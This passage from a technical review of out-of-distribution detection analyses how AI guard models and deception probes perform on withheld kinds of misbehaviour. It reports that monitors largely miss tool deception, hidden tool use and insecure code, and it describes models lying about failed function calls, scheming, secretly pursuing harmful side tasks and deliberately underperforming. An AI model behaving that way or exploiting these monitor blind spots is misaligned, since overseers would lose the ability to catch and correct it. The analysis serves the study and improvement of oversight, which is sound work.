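For the audit, Feng and colleagues gave a judge model a written description of each type and asked whether sampled conversations fitted it. The judge matched between 93% and 100% of the test conversations. Feng and colleagues attribute most of the matches in the training data to mistakes by the judge. Their printed examples don't show whether they are right, because these are test conversations that the judge did not match, such as a plain answer about a recipe for parmesan puffs in the sycophancy set. If the 7.8% for controlling were accurate, about 6,600 training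 conversations would contain the behaviour. Controlling is also the type that the guard models catch most often, so it is the weakest example of a withheld type.

Pretraining is a larger gap because the guard models start from Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5, general language models that were almost certainly trained on discussions of flattery, manipulation and insecure code. Feng and colleagues accept this but argue that a guard model learns what counts as unsafe from its later training. The low recall on several types supports this argument. But pretraining may still have helped on the types with high recall, so recall could be lower for a failure that no text describes.

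### What the guard model caught

All the scores below use a threshold that 1% of familiar safe conversations exceed. That is only about 22 of 2,160 conversations, so the true false-alarm rate could easily be anywhere from 0.6% to 1.5%. The table shows recall for monitors based on the nine-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2.

| Test set | Guard model | Ensemble of five | Stated uncertainty | Guard model with two OOD detectors |
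|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8% | 90.3% | 32.4% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 48.4% | 21.2% | 70.0% |
| Tool deception | 0.6% | 0.3% | 1.9% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 0.2% | 7.7% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 28.8% | 2.9% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 48.2% | 11.1% | 59.9% |
| Controlling | 82.7% | 80.4% | 4.6% | 89.7% |
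| Published average | 38.8% | 37.1% | 10.3% | 45.7% |
| Average of the seven withheld types | 31.3% | 29.5% | 7.1% | 39.2% |

The published averages overstate performance on new misbehaviour because they include the familiar unsafe conversations as an eighth test set. The guard model's average recall on the withheld types alone was 31.3%, about a third of its recall on familiar misbehaviour.

Detection rates varied widely around that average. On insecure code, the guard model caught nothing, although flagging conversations at random would have caught 1%. It evidently scored the insecure code as less suspicious than many harmless conversations. Feng and colleagues describe how this can happen with tool deception. In the training data, function calls always succeed and the label is always "safe". The guard model learns that function calls are safe, and applies this to a conversation in which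 the call fails and the assistant lies about it. The classifier in the previous section made a similar error when it confidently labelled dogs as trucks.

### Ensembles and stated uncertainty

The ensemble of five guard models did slightly worse than a single one. Feng and colleagues found that the five members' scores were highly correlated, so the ensemble behaved much like one model. This may be partly because all five started from the same pretrained network. With the seven-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, an ensemble raised average recall on the withheld types from 24.0% to 25.8%, so overall, ensembling made little difference.

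These results don't test whether disagreement between the members would reveal new misbehaviour, because the ensemble's score was the highest score that any member gave. If four members put the probability of "unsafe" at 5% and the fifth puts it at 60%, the ensemble's score is 60%, just as it would be if all five gave 60%. Mutual information, which measures the disagreement, is about 0.15 in the first case and zero in the second. The high correlation suggests that mutual information would have been low on most conversations, but Feng and colleagues do not report it.

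They also asked a model how certain it was that a conversation followed a set of written rules. This is the most direct way to get an uncertainty score from a language model, but it worked badly. With four of the six base models, it caught almost nothing, even among familiar unsafe conversations. This is probably partly because a model asked for a number tends to repeat a few values. If more than 1% of safe conversations receive the highest value, any threshold that flags anything will exceed a 1% false-alarm limit. With the nine-billion Gemma model, allowing 2% false alarms instead of 1% raised the published average from 10.3% to 28.4%.

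### Adding OOD detectors

Feng and colleagues combined the guard model with two detectors that don't try to judge safety. The first uses perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts the next piece of text. They trained a model to predict safe conversations and averaged its perplexity over each new one. The second is the Mahalanobis distance from the features of safe training conversations. The combined score is

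S = S_guard + λ · S_OOD

They chose the largest weight λ that did not reduce recall on familiar unsafe conversations. No withheld type influenced this choice.

The two detectors raised average recall on the withheld types by 7.9 percentage points. Nearly all the improvement was on types that the guard model already partly recognised. Recall rose by 24 points on jailbreaks and 14 on scheming, but stayed below 3% on tool deception, hidden tool use and insecure code. The Mahalanobis distance alone reached 8.5% on hidden tool use, but adding perplexity lowered it again.

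Much of perplexity's weakness comes from averaging. A flattering reply is full of unusual words, while a lie about a function call may differ from an honest answer in only a few. If 490 words in a conversation have a perplexity of 2 and ten have a perplexity of 8, the average is only 2.12. Those ten words barely change the average, just as a shift in one of 200 features barely changes a distance computed over all of them.

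The Mahalanobis distance suffers from feature collapse, in which a model's features lose distinctions that training did not need. In a plot of one guard model's features, familiar conversations lay mostly along a line from safe to unsafe. Sycophantic and controlling conversations also lay along this line, and the detector helped less with them, in relative terms, than with types further from it. Relative gains can mislead. In that model, recall on insecure code rose from 0.0% to 3.2%, an infinite relative increase that would make little practical difference.

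The Mahalanobis result may also look better than it should because of how Feng and colleagues chose which version to report. They tried six versions, taking features from the pretrained model or the guard model and combining them over the conversation in three ways. The version in the main results uses the guard model's features at the last token (a word or part of one) and raised recall on the withheld types by 6.8 points. The other five raised it by between 0.6 and 2.1. They give a sensible reason for using the last token, which is that the guard model's verdict comes from there. But if they picked this version because of its score on the withheld types, those types influenced the design.

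Feng and colleagues claim that a small guard model with out-of-distribution detectors can match one 20 times larger. This holds for Qwen2.5, where the 1.5-billion-parameter model with both detectors caught 29.9% of withheld misbehaviour and the 32-billion model alone caught 28.5%. It doesn't hold for Gemma 2, where the smallest model with both detectors caught 27.4% and the largest alone caught 32.9%. Adding the detectors to the largest Gemma model raised its catch rate by only 0.4 percentage points. Feng and colleagues suspect that this model's training settings were poor, since they used the same settings for every size.

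### False alarms on harmless Swahili

MOOD includes 500 safe conversations machine-translated into Swahili to measure how monitors respond to harmless but unfamiliar input. The next table shows the share of these conversations that each monitor flagged and its average recall on the seven withheld types, both at the same threshold.

| Monitor | Withheld misbehaviour caught | Harmless Swahili flagged |
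|---|---|---|
| Guard model | 31.3% | 0.0% |
| Guard ensemble | 29.5% | 0.0% |
| Guard model + stated uncertainty | 34.0% | 1.1% |
| Guard model + perplexity | 36.3% | 10.9% |
| Guard model + Mahalanobis distance | 38.1% | 98.4% |
| Guard model + both detectors | 39.2% | 97.8% |

The Mahalanobis distance flagged almost every Swahili conversation. If 2% of a service's harmless traffic were in Swahili, this alone would raise false alarms from 1% to 2.9% of harmless conversations. Perplexity looks like the better choice, because it gave more than half of the Mahalanobis distance's improvement in recall with about a ninth of the false alarms.

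Feng and colleagues then added 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the data from which they computed the distance. False alarms on Swahili fell from 98.4% to 7.6%, and published average recall stayed at 44.8%. A simplified example shows how so few conversations can reduce false alarms so much. Suppose the distance is computed from 40,000 conversations whose features have a variance of 1 in some direction, and Swahili lies 50 units away in that direction. Adding 20 Swahili conversations raises the variance to about 2.25, which cuts the squared distance of the next Swahili conversation from 2,500 to about 1,110.

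This repair takes little work once somebody has noticed the problem and checked that the conversations are harmless. But a public service would have to repeat it for every unfamiliar language, file format and hobby among its users. The remaining 7.6% is also still far above the intended 1%. The repair could make the detector less sensitive to misbehaviour in Swahili, since unsafe Swahili conversations would now look more familiar too. MOOD has no unsafe Swahili conversations, so it can't be used to test this. It also can't rule out that the guard model has a perfect record on harmless Swahili only because it classifies everything in Swahili as safe.

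### More kinds of misbehaviour in training

Developers of real guard models train on many more kinds of misbehaviour than MOOD's training set contains, and a model trained on enough kinds might recognise a new one without an OOD detector. Adding six of the seven types to the training data and testing on the seventh would not settle this, because the types can resemble one another. For example, adding hidden tool use to the training data raised recall on tool deception from 0.6% to 28.4%.

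Feng and colleagues therefore compared two ways to use the same six types. In the "union", six guard models each train on the original data plus one type, and a conversation counts as caught if any of them flags it. In "all-but-one", a single guard model trains on the original data plus all six. Both approaches benefit if one of the six happens to resemble the withheld type, but only the all-but-one model can learn from the combination. These are the results for the nine-billion-parameter Gemma model.

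| Withheld type | Original guard model | Union | All-but-one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 68.6% | 61.2% |
| Tool deception | 0.6% | 28.4% | 30.7% |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 23.5% | 40.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.9% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 58.4% | 81.6% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.8% | 58.2% |
| Controlling | 82.7% | 90.7% | 88.5% |

Training on the combination helped a lot with scheming and hidden tool use, hurt performance on jailbreaks, and made little difference elsewhere. With all six base models, all-but-one did better than the union on scheming and worse on controlling. Feng and colleagues conclude that diverse training data help with some new types, but not reliably.

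The comparison is somewhat unfair to the all-but-one model because each model in the union has its own 1% false-alarm rate, so together they could flag between 1% and 6% of familiar safe conversations. Where recall is equal, the all-but-one model probably raises fewer false alarms. Its average recall over the seven types was 51.8%, compared with 39.2% for the original guard model with both OOD detectors. If developers can get labelled examples of more kinds of misbehaviour, they should probably do that first, though the model will still miss some types, as it did with insecure code.

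A broader training set can coincide with worse detection. In *AutoMonitor-Bench*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on 153,581 examples of good and bad behaviour by AI systems. They tested it on specification gaming, which they treat as unseen and which means exploiting a loophole in how a task is scored instead of doing the task. The model missed 49% of these cases before the training and 70% after it. False alarms fell overall, so the model may have become less likely to raise any alarm rather than worse at telling good behaviour from bad. It answered only yes or no, so there was no threshold to adjust for a fair comparison.

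### Probes for deception

A probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal features as input instead of its text. Deception probes serve as alarms, as guard models do, and are trained on examples of honest and dishonest answers. In 2026, several groups tested whether these probes detect kinds of deception absent from their training examples.

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, argue that deception is too varied for a single probe. They trained each probe on simple factual statements, which the model processed once when instructed to be honest and once when instructed to deceive. The wording of the instructions explained 71% of the variation in performance between probes, much more than the choice of facts or layer. A standard probe averaged an AUROC of 0.689 across ten deception datasets. The best single replacement, chosen on separate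 validation examples, improved this by 0.032. Choosing the best probe for each dataset, from a set aimed at different types of deception, improved it by 0.108.

The 0.108 is too optimistic, because Natarajan and colleagues chose those probes using the same data they scored them on, but it is unlikely to be all luck. When they split each dataset in half, the best probe on one half was also the best on the other 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. On artificial datasets for 16 types of deception, the probe designed for a type beat the standard one in 12 cases. They recommend that organisations decide which deception worries them and build a probe for it. This is reasonable advice for known types, but organisations can't design a probe for a type they haven't thought of.

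Probes seem to fail on new types of misbehaviour mostly because they learn the wrong features, rather than because the model lacks the right ones. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on role-played deception and tested it on three other datasets. Its AUROC was 0.874 when a model denied insider trading under questioning, 0.706 when the model concealed the trading in a report, and 0.606 when it deliberately underperformed on a test. Probes that used only 100 principal components from the role-play data, but were trained directly on those datasets, scored between 0.87 and 0.95.

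After the earlier experiments on photographs, engineers still could not tell which components would help with an unseen class. Yoo and Skapars found a partial answer for text. They had a language model describe what each component seemed to represent and rate how well it would apply elsewhere, then trained the probe on the 19 highest-rated components. This raised the AUROC from 0.706 to 0.881 on the insider-trading reports and from 0.606 to 0.662 on deliberate underperformance, without using any examples from the new datasets. They tested only one small model and one training dataset, but a vibration engineer might try something similar by keeping only features with a physical meaning.

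In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found that probes trained on one kind of true and false statement, such as facts about the world or about fiction, generally worked on the others. However, they scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, where a model abandons its own answer to agree with the user. A single probe trained on every kind together did well on all of them. This shows that the model has a shared signal, but because no kind was withheld from training, it doesn't show whether the probe would work on a new one. The result also qualifies the conclusion of Natarajan and colleagues, who trained each of their probes on one pair of instructions rather than on several kinds of deception at once.

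The most encouraging results come from much larger training sets. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) collected 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, labelled by whether the model said something it had reason to believe was false. They tested probes on AI agents that secretly carried out a harmful side task during ordinary work, and the best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987. Performance was still rising at the largest training size, about 153,000 transcripts, although for most probes the last fourfold increase in data added less than 0.03.

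The number of sources mattered less than the number of transcripts. With 39,000 training transcripts, using 28 sources instead of 14 changed the average AUROC by at most 0.005. This seems to conflict with MOOD, where adding six types to the training data helped a lot while increasing its size by only about a tenth. A likely explanation is that all 28 sources train the monitor on the same distinction, between what a model believes and what it says, and 19 of them use the same format of a conversation followed by a question about honesty. MOOD's types have much less in common. For example, a monitor can learn to spot either insecure code or flattery without learning anything about the other.

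A probe can also fail when the lying comes about in a different way. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, compared models told to lie with models trained to deny a hidden behaviour. Three detectors that used internal features or output probabilities had a median balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on lies and on honest answers) of 0.81 to 0.85 on the instructed lies, but 0.50 to 0.65 on the trained denials, where 0.50 is chance. The researchers had used the models' written reasoning to check that the denials contradicted what the models believed. They found little evidence of such a contradiction in most earlier test models.

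Hollinsworth and colleagues later tested their probes on seven of the same kinds of models trained to lie and one of their own. The AUROC was above 0.90 on five of the eight, 0.81 and 0.83 on two, and 0.63 on a model trained to underperform at mathematics. The probes' training data may not explain these results, because a method that used no probe did about as well. The researchers asked each model whether it had answered truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to admitting and denying the lie. The median AUROC of this method was 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the probe.

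## Whether withheld types represent failures nobody has seen

The researchers already knew about the types of misbehaviour that they withheld from the monitors. Failures that people have already labelled may be more common or more conspicuous than those nobody has noticed yet, and so easier for a detector as well. If so, a detector could pass the test and still miss a failure that nobody has seen before.

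One way to check is to run the same detector both on classes removed from its training data for the test and on types that were never in its label set. An astronomy project has done this.

### Transients outside the label set

The Zwicky Transient Facility, at Palomar Observatory in California, surveys the night sky and sends out up to a million alerts a night about objects that have changed. Some are transients, such as exploding stars, which brighten and then fade. Astronomers identify a transient most reliably from its spectrum (its light spread out by wavelength), but they can classify only a few thousand this way each year. They therefore need software to choose which transients get a spectrum, and a new kind of object could first stand out in that software's output.

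*Photometric classification and out-of-taxonomy detection of ZTF transients with FLARE* (Sasli, Fontinele Nunes and colleagues, 2026) describes software of this kind. FLARE uses decision trees to classify a transient from its brightness over time, mostly in two colour bands, and from catalogue data about its surroundings, such as its position relative to the nearest galaxy.

The benchmark has 10,497 transients in six classes: three kinds of supernova, active galactic nuclei, cataclysmic variables (pairs of stars with repeated outbursts) and tidal disruption events (stars torn apart by black holes). Another 53 objects fall outside these classes. Of these, 37 are classical novae (thermonuclear outbursts on white dwarf stars). The other 16 belong to five stranger families with one to six members each, such as calcium-rich transients.

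FLARE's alarm computes 14 scores for each object, including entropy, energy and Mahalanobis distance, and averages the object's percentile ranks across those scores. The table lists what it caught without any labelled examples of the outside families.

| Intended false-alarm rate | Measured false-alarm rate | Novae detected (of 37) | Stranger objects detected (of 16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.1% | 7 | 1 |
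| 5% | 6.5% | 21 | 3 |
| 10% | 13% | 30 | 5 |

The novae had an AUROC of 0.92, but the alarm caught only 19% of them at the strictest setting. The 16 stranger objects had an AUROC of 0.73. The detection rates for both groups are very uncertain, with 95% intervals of 9% to 34% for the novae and, if the 16 objects count as independent draws, about 0.2% to 30% for the others.

Sasli and colleagues suggest that the stranger families are hard to detect because astronomers define them by features of their spectra, which brightness in two colours may not reveal. They call this plausible but add that 16 objects in five families are too few to prove it. Novae differ more visibly because they occur in our own galaxy and so have no host galaxy. Adding data about host galaxies raised the detection rate for novae from 3% to 19%.

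### Deleted classes against real outsiders

The usual test, which deletes a class from training, gave better results for at least one class. With tidal disruption events deleted, the energy score alone caught 61% of them at an intended 1% false-alarm rate, compared with 12% of the novae. A deleted class could also be hard to detect. In a version without host data, the energy score caught only 2% of deleted cataclysmic variables.

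Sasli and colleagues then tested whether deleted classes help in choosing a score. Choosing one by its results on five deleted classes raised the average AUROC on the sixth from 0.75 to 0.81, but lowered it on the outside families from 0.62 to 0.55. They attribute the difference to the deleted classes being coherent and well sampled, while the outside families are small.

Their description doesn't make clear how they made the second comparison. They may have chosen a score using the deleted classes and applied it to the outside families, in which case the deleted classes were a poor basis for the choice. Or they may have chosen a score using some outside families and tested it on the others, in which case they had too few examples to choose well. The explanation about small families fits the second reading better, but only the first would show directly that deleted classes are a poor guide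 to real outsiders.

Small size also can't explain why the outside families started at 0.62 and the deleted classes at 0.75, because with a fixed score, a small family's AUROC is less precise but not lower on average. The missing spectral information is a likelier cause. However, chance could account for much of the outside families' drop from 0.62 to 0.55. When there are many familiar objects to compare with, a family's AUROC is the average percentile of its members' scores. If the percentiles are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average over four members has a standard deviation of 0.14, twice the size of that drop.

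Labels from one new family made the alarm worse at finding others. Fitting a simple model to combine the scores, using 11 confirmed tidal disruption events, reduced detection of the outside objects from 19% to 7%. The model had probably learned to recognise tidal disruption events rather than novelty in general. In *Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection*, labelled anomalies also sometimes made other types harder to detect, though they improved detection of unseen anomalies that resembled them. A handful of labels from several families worked better in FLARE, improving detection of four of the five families left out. Training guard models on six kinds of misbehaviour likewise helped them detect some new kinds.

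Adding labelled examples from the same family as the withheld objects helped far more. With 11 novae added as a seventh class, FLARE detected 83% of the remaining novae, so the data already contained the information needed to recognise them. But for four of the stranger families, adding the few other known members of each object's family led to one detection in 16 attempts.

Those first labels have to come from people. In a simulated review, an astronomer inspected the 20 highest-ranked objects at a time, and the software learned from each batch. After inspecting 100 of the 1,628 objects, the astronomer had found 60% of the 53 outsiders, compared with 34% using a fixed ranking. After 250 inspections, the figures were 83% and 66%. The simulation assumed the astronomer made no mistakes, and outsiders made up 3.3% of the objects, far more than in the real stream of alerts.

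### When only the data source changed

FLARE now runs on Fritz, a platform where astronomers manage their observations. Fritz supplied a median of 93 measurements per object, compared with 26 in the benchmark. With Fritz's data, the false-alarm rate at the 1% setting rose from 0.6% to 2.4% for the same 1,555 familiar objects, so the denser measurements alone had made them look stranger. Resetting the alarm threshold using Fritz data brought the rate back to 0.6% on a slightly larger set.

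Fritz also reanalyses each object as new measurements arrive, which gives the alarm more chances to go off. At the 1% setting, the alarm flagged about 10% of familiar objects at least once within 100 days. With 6.8 new objects a day, that is about five false alarms a week. Sasli and colleagues therefore set the deployed alarm to allow about one false alarm a week. At that setting, it caught 27 of 78 outside objects, mostly novae.

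Moving a detector to a machine with a faster sensor, or running it every minute instead of every hour, is likely to cause similar changes even if no new fault occurs.

### Withheld types that are harder than the real thing

Withheld common types can be harder to detect than rare ones. *A Benchmark Protocol and Fairness Analysis Towards Open-Set EEG Seizure Type Classification* withheld each of its four common seizure types in turn and also tested the four rare types. Averaged over seven scores, the AUROC was 0.57 for the withheld common types and 0.62 for the rare ones. Two of the common types are catch-all labels for seizures that lack the features needed for a more specific name. They overlap with the other types, which makes them hard to detect when withheld. The pattern reversed in the round that withheld tonic-clonic seizures, where the scores detected those seizures above chance but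 the rare types only at about chance level.

The seizure study warns that its scores may reflect new patients as well as new seizure types. But new patients probably don't explain the gap between 0.57 and 0.62, because the familiar recordings and the withheld ones used to calculate the 0.57 also came from patients absent from training. A bigger weakness is that all the recordings of rare types came from just 17 patients.

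*Testing the Test* (2026) describes an extreme version of the problem for anomaly detectors. When a withheld class overlaps the normal data, the detector's AUROC on that class can drop sharply, even well below 0.5, which means it tends to rank the anomalies as more normal than the normal data. Such a result is little evidence of how the detector would respond to something truly different. The paper recommends measuring the overlap before using such a test as evidence that a detector can find anomalies in general.

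### Fault types as the sample

Even if withheld types resembled future ones perfectly, most tests include too few of them to support strong conclusions. Suppose evaluators set a standard in advance, such as flagging at least 80% of a type's recordings at a 1% false-alarm rate. Each type then counts as either detected or missed. Suppose also that the k types in the test are independent random draws from the same population as future types. If the detector misses a share q of that population, the probability that it detects all k is

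(1 − q)ᵏ

The 95% upper bound on q is the value that makes this probability 5%:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/k)

| Types tested, all detected | Upper bound on the chance of missing the next type |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 7 | 35% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

A detector that catches all five types tested could therefore still miss up to 45% of future types. This is an upper bound, and a best guess would be lower. If every value of q was equally plausible before the test, the chance of missing the next type after k detections and no misses is 1/(k + 2), or 14% for five types. With seven types tested, a single miss raises the upper bound from 35% to 52%.

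In the bearing study by Jalayer and colleagues, the mixed ensemble flagged more than 80% of the recordings of each of the five withheld faults, with a false-alarm rate of about 10%. If the standard allowed that higher rate, the ensemble would meet it and the bound would be 45%. But three of the five faults were outer-ring damage in different positions. Counting those as one type leaves three types and raises the bound to 63%.

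Thousands of windows per type don't lower the bound, because they only give a more precise detection rate for that type, and rates can vary widely between types. *From Flows to Functions* (2025) tested a classifier that recognises internet-connected devices, such as cameras, from their network traffic. Of 22 device types absent from training, the classifier rejected ten over 99% of the time and another three over half the time, but it struggled to reject the other nine consistently.

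The same applies to average recall over k types with n independent windows each. If recall has a variance of σ² between types and the average variance within a type is w, the variance of the measured average is

σ²/k + w/(kn)

More windows per type reduce only the second term. Suppose average recall is 80% and its standard deviation between types is 30 points, so that σ² = 0.09 and w = 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.09 = 0.07. With five types and 20 windows each, the standard error is 13.7 points. With 10,000 windows each, it is still 13.4 points. Fifty types with 20 windows each reduce it to 4.3 points, using 1,000 windows in total instead of 50,000.

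### Why the next type may come from a different population

The bound assumes that future fault types are like the tested ones, which is doubtful given how people discover faults. For example, half of all fault types might produce a strong signal and half a weak one. If engineers have found and labelled 90% of the strong types but only 10% of the weak ones, strong types make up 90% of the labelled types but only 10% of those still to be discovered.

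A detector that catches every strong type and no weak one would catch 90% of labelled types and 10% of future ones. If evaluators withheld five labelled types at random, it would catch all five with probability 0.9⁵, or 59%. They would then report an upper bound of 45% on the share of types missed, although the detector misses 90% of future types. The arithmetic is correct, but the bound applies only to labelled types because the five were drawn from them.

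The numbers in this example are invented, but the survey behind FLARE has a similar selection effect. Astronomers had classified 81% of its brighter transients by their spectra but only 41% of the fainter ones. The 7,631 unclassified objects are half a magnitude fainter on average. Even the 53 outsiders are an imperfect stand-in for the unknown, because astronomers already had a name for each family and enough light to identify each object.

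The population can also change over time. A redesigned machine can fail in ways the old one could not, and an attacker may look for attacks the current detector misses. Distance-controlled splits can show how quickly detection declines as withheld types get farther from the known ones, but nobody can know in advance how far away an undiscovered fault will be.

### Types discovered after training

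A fault type discovered only after the training data ended is a better stand-in for an unseen failure, because nobody could have chosen it for being easy to withhold. Such types appear regularly in computer security. In *Improving Zero-Day Malware Testing Methodology Using Statistically Significant Time-Lagged Test Samples*, Berlin and Saxe (2016) proposed using samples from a later period to estimate how well a product stops malware new to the security community. They calculated that a proper evaluation needs tens of thousands of malware samples and around a million or more harmless files.

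A later sample is not necessarily a new type. *AndroTruth* (2025), a collection of Android malware, therefore separates later samples of known families from samples of families absent from training. Classifiers did much worse on later samples of known families than in a random split, so part of any decline on new families is due to time. One test set had 2,896 samples from 87 new families, and a classifier assigned them to 34 known families. Detecting all 87 families would lower the upper bound on the share of new families missed to about 3% if the families were independent. The bound would be higher if some of them shared code.

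In *Deep learning for distinguishing normal versus abnormal chest radiographs*, Nabulsi, Sellergren and colleagues (2021) tested a detector on one disease they had withheld from training, tuberculosis, and one that was new to medicine, COVID-19. They trained it on about 250,000 X-rays from India, all taken in 2018 or earlier, after removing all known tuberculosis cases. The AUROC was 0.95 and 0.97 on two tuberculosis datasets but only 0.68 and 0.65 on two COVID-19 datasets. At first sight, the detector did far better on the deliberately withheld disease than on the new one.

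Most of that gap arises because the test scored the alarm on whether patients had COVID-19, while the alarm is designed to detect any abnormality. Between 25% and 32% of the X-rays from patients without COVID-19 showed some other problem, and many patients with COVID-19 have normal X-rays, which no alarm of this kind could flag. When Nabulsi and colleagues scored the alarm on whether each image was abnormal, the AUROC was 0.86 on both COVID-19 datasets and 0.91 to 0.93 on the tuberculosis ones. The remaining difference is small, and the datasets also came from different hospitals and countries.

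The X-ray study also distinguishes a new disease from a new sign of disease. COVID-19 can cause cloudy areas in the lungs that look like those of other infections. A machine fault can likewise have a new cause but a familiar vibration, so recordings of a fault discovered later may not look new.

*COVID-19-CT-CXR* reports another test on the same disease. A one-class model trained on 37,829 X-rays without COVID-19 reached an AUROC of 0.828 on 184 images with the disease and 184 without. But the COVID-19 images came from published articles and the others from a hospital dataset, so the model may have been responding partly to the source of the images.

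### Incident archives

Engineers could run a similar test on a machine's maintenance archive. They would note when each fault type first appeared, train the detector on data from before a chosen date, and test it on the types that appeared later. Moving the date forward a year at a time would give several tests from one archive. Later recordings of known faults and healthy machines would control for the passage of time, as in *AndroTruth*. None of the bearing, chiller or engine studies described earlier did this.

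An archive also contains faults that developed naturally, whereas laboratory faults are often artificial. Vieira and colleagues discuss a dataset from Paderborn University with 12 artificially damaged bearings and 14 that wore out in accelerated lifetime tests. Earlier work had found that models trained on the artificial damage did poorly on the natural damage, even though both included inner-ring and outer-ring faults. Vieira and colleagues therefore used only the naturally damaged bearings and healthy ones.

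Archives leave out faults that nobody traced. If a machine failed and the crew replaced it without finding the cause, they may have recorded the cause as "worn out" or "unknown". Inspecting a random sample of those machines would be expensive, but it could reveal fault types that alarms and complaints never would.

### Types chosen by outsiders

If one team builds a detector and another chooses the surprises, the builders cannot fit the detector to the test. The US defence research agency DARPA separated the two roles in its SAIL-ON programme. *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (Kejriwal and Thomas, 2025) describes a simulator for the programme that can change the rules of Monopoly, for example by adding dice, recolouring properties or stretching the tax squares. Other teams built the players, which had to react without going offline to retrain.

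*Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021) reports one team's results from an independent evaluator. The team's player detected 75% to 90% of changes to attributes such as price or colour, 40% to 48% of new kinds of object, and 32% to 52% of changes in representation, such as a rearranged board. How often it detected a type of change did not match how much that change hurt its play. It won about 76% of ordinary games and 75% to 82% of games with a changed representation, despite missing about half or more of those changes, but only 29% of games with the hardest new objects. Evaluators should therefore record how much harm each missed change would have done, as well as how many changes the detector missed.

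*The LHC Olympics 2020* (Kasieczka, Nachman and colleagues, 2021) describes a blind test in particle physics with sharper differences between the development and test data. Teams developed their methods on simulated collisions that included a known example of a new particle. They then received three "black boxes" of about a million collisions each, without being told what was inside. The first contained 834 collisions involving a particle that decayed in the same pattern as the development example but had a different mass. Four of nine blind entries found roughly the right mass.

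The third box contained a particle with a different structure and two ways of decaying, and all five entries missed it. The particle was less familiar and also harder to find, because Kasieczka and colleagues had chosen the numbers so that a team would need to find both decays to get a clear signal. They think that methods tuned too closely to the development example were also part of the reason.

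The second box contained no new particle, but four of the five teams reported one. A blind test for machine faults should include a similar control, such as recordings from a healthy machine that the developers have never seen.

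## What can be guaranteed about unseen faults

Tests on withheld fault types and blind tests give evidence about the faults they include, but a guarantee would have to cover every fault that could occur later. No useful detector can have such a guarantee without an assumption about what new faults look like.

### Every useful detector has a blind spot

A detector that flagged every recording would be useless, so a useful one must leave some possible recordings unflagged. If a new fault produces only those recordings, the detector will miss it every time, whatever score it uses. Better training only changes which recordings go unflagged.

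Flagging some recordings at random barely raises the recall a detector can guarantee for unseen faults. A new fault may produce recordings that look exactly like familiar ones, and a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate would flag only 1% of them. It therefore cannot guarantee a recall above 1% for every possible fault.

Familiar data alone cannot rule out a hidden fault. Real faults may rarely be as well hidden as the argument assumes, but networks that discard features have a larger blind spot than it requires.

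### Overlap between familiar and new data

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, worked out which assumptions would be enough for detection to be learnable. In their terms, a domain is a familiar distribution paired with a distribution of new data, and a domain space is the set of domains that might be real. An engineer knows the space but not which domain is real, and the training data come only from the familiar distribution. Detection is learnable if some training method, given enough familiar data, gets arbitrarily close to the best available detector in every domain of the space.

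Detection is not learnable in the space of all domains, because familiar and new data can overlap. In the earlier example with normal distributions, the new data could centre on either +2 or −2. The best AUROC was 0.92 in each case, but no single ranking achieves it in both. We cannot tell from the training data which case is real.

Fang and colleagues turn this into a condition that every learnable space must meet. If two kinds of new data are possible with the same familiar data, the best AUROC against a mixture of the two must equal the weighted average of the best AUROCs against each alone. Here the average is 0.92, but the best AUROC against an even mixture is 0.86, achieved by ranking values by their distance from 0. Adding more of the familiar data would not close that gap.

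Detection can also fail when familiar and new data never overlap. Fang and colleagues prove that this can happen even if the family of classifiers has a finite VC dimension, which is enough to make learning possible in ordinary classification. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that the family can split in every possible way. For fully connected neural networks, detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible recordings is finite and the network is large enough. The number of possible digital recordings is finite, but a window of 2,048 readings at 16 bits each has about 10^9,864 possible values, so the result is of no practical help.

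Fang and colleagues also show when detection is learnable if there is a finite list of possible familiar distributions and recordings stay within fixed limits. It is learnable exactly when, for each familiar distribution on the list, one detector is close to the best against every kind of new data that might accompany it. For a machine, engineers must therefore be able to describe the possible new faults well enough to show that one detector suits them all. They conclude that nobody should expect a single method to work everywhere.

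### Many worlds behind one sample

Their result for data without overlap depends on the detectors' limited flexibility. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that unlimited flexibility would not help.

Suppose a sensor's familiar readings are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and an engineer has collected 10,000 of them. Perhaps every value in that range is familiar and the next fault will produce a reading of 2. Or perhaps familiar readings never fall in a gap one millionth wide around 0.37, and the next fault will always produce exactly 0.37. Even without a gap, the chance that all 10,000 readings miss that narrow strip is

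(1 − 0.000001)^10,000 ≈ 99%

The sample therefore gives almost no evidence about whether the gap exists. The same sample would also fit a gap around 0.52 or any other value. A detector that accepts 0.37 misses the fault if the gap is there, but one that flags every value where a gap might be flags all familiar readings. Collecting more readings doesn't solve the problem, because the gap could be narrower still.

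Garov and Chaudhuri use this construction to set a floor on the error rate. Let α be the share of recordings that come from the new fault, and λ the detector's worst error rate in any of these worlds. The detector can accept a given reading with a probability of at most λ/α. Otherwise, its misses alone would push the error rate above λ in the world where the fault produces that reading. It must therefore flag at least 1 − λ/α of familiar readings. If the gap is very narrow, this gives

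λ ≥ (1 − α)(1 − λ/α), and so λ ≥ α(1 − α)

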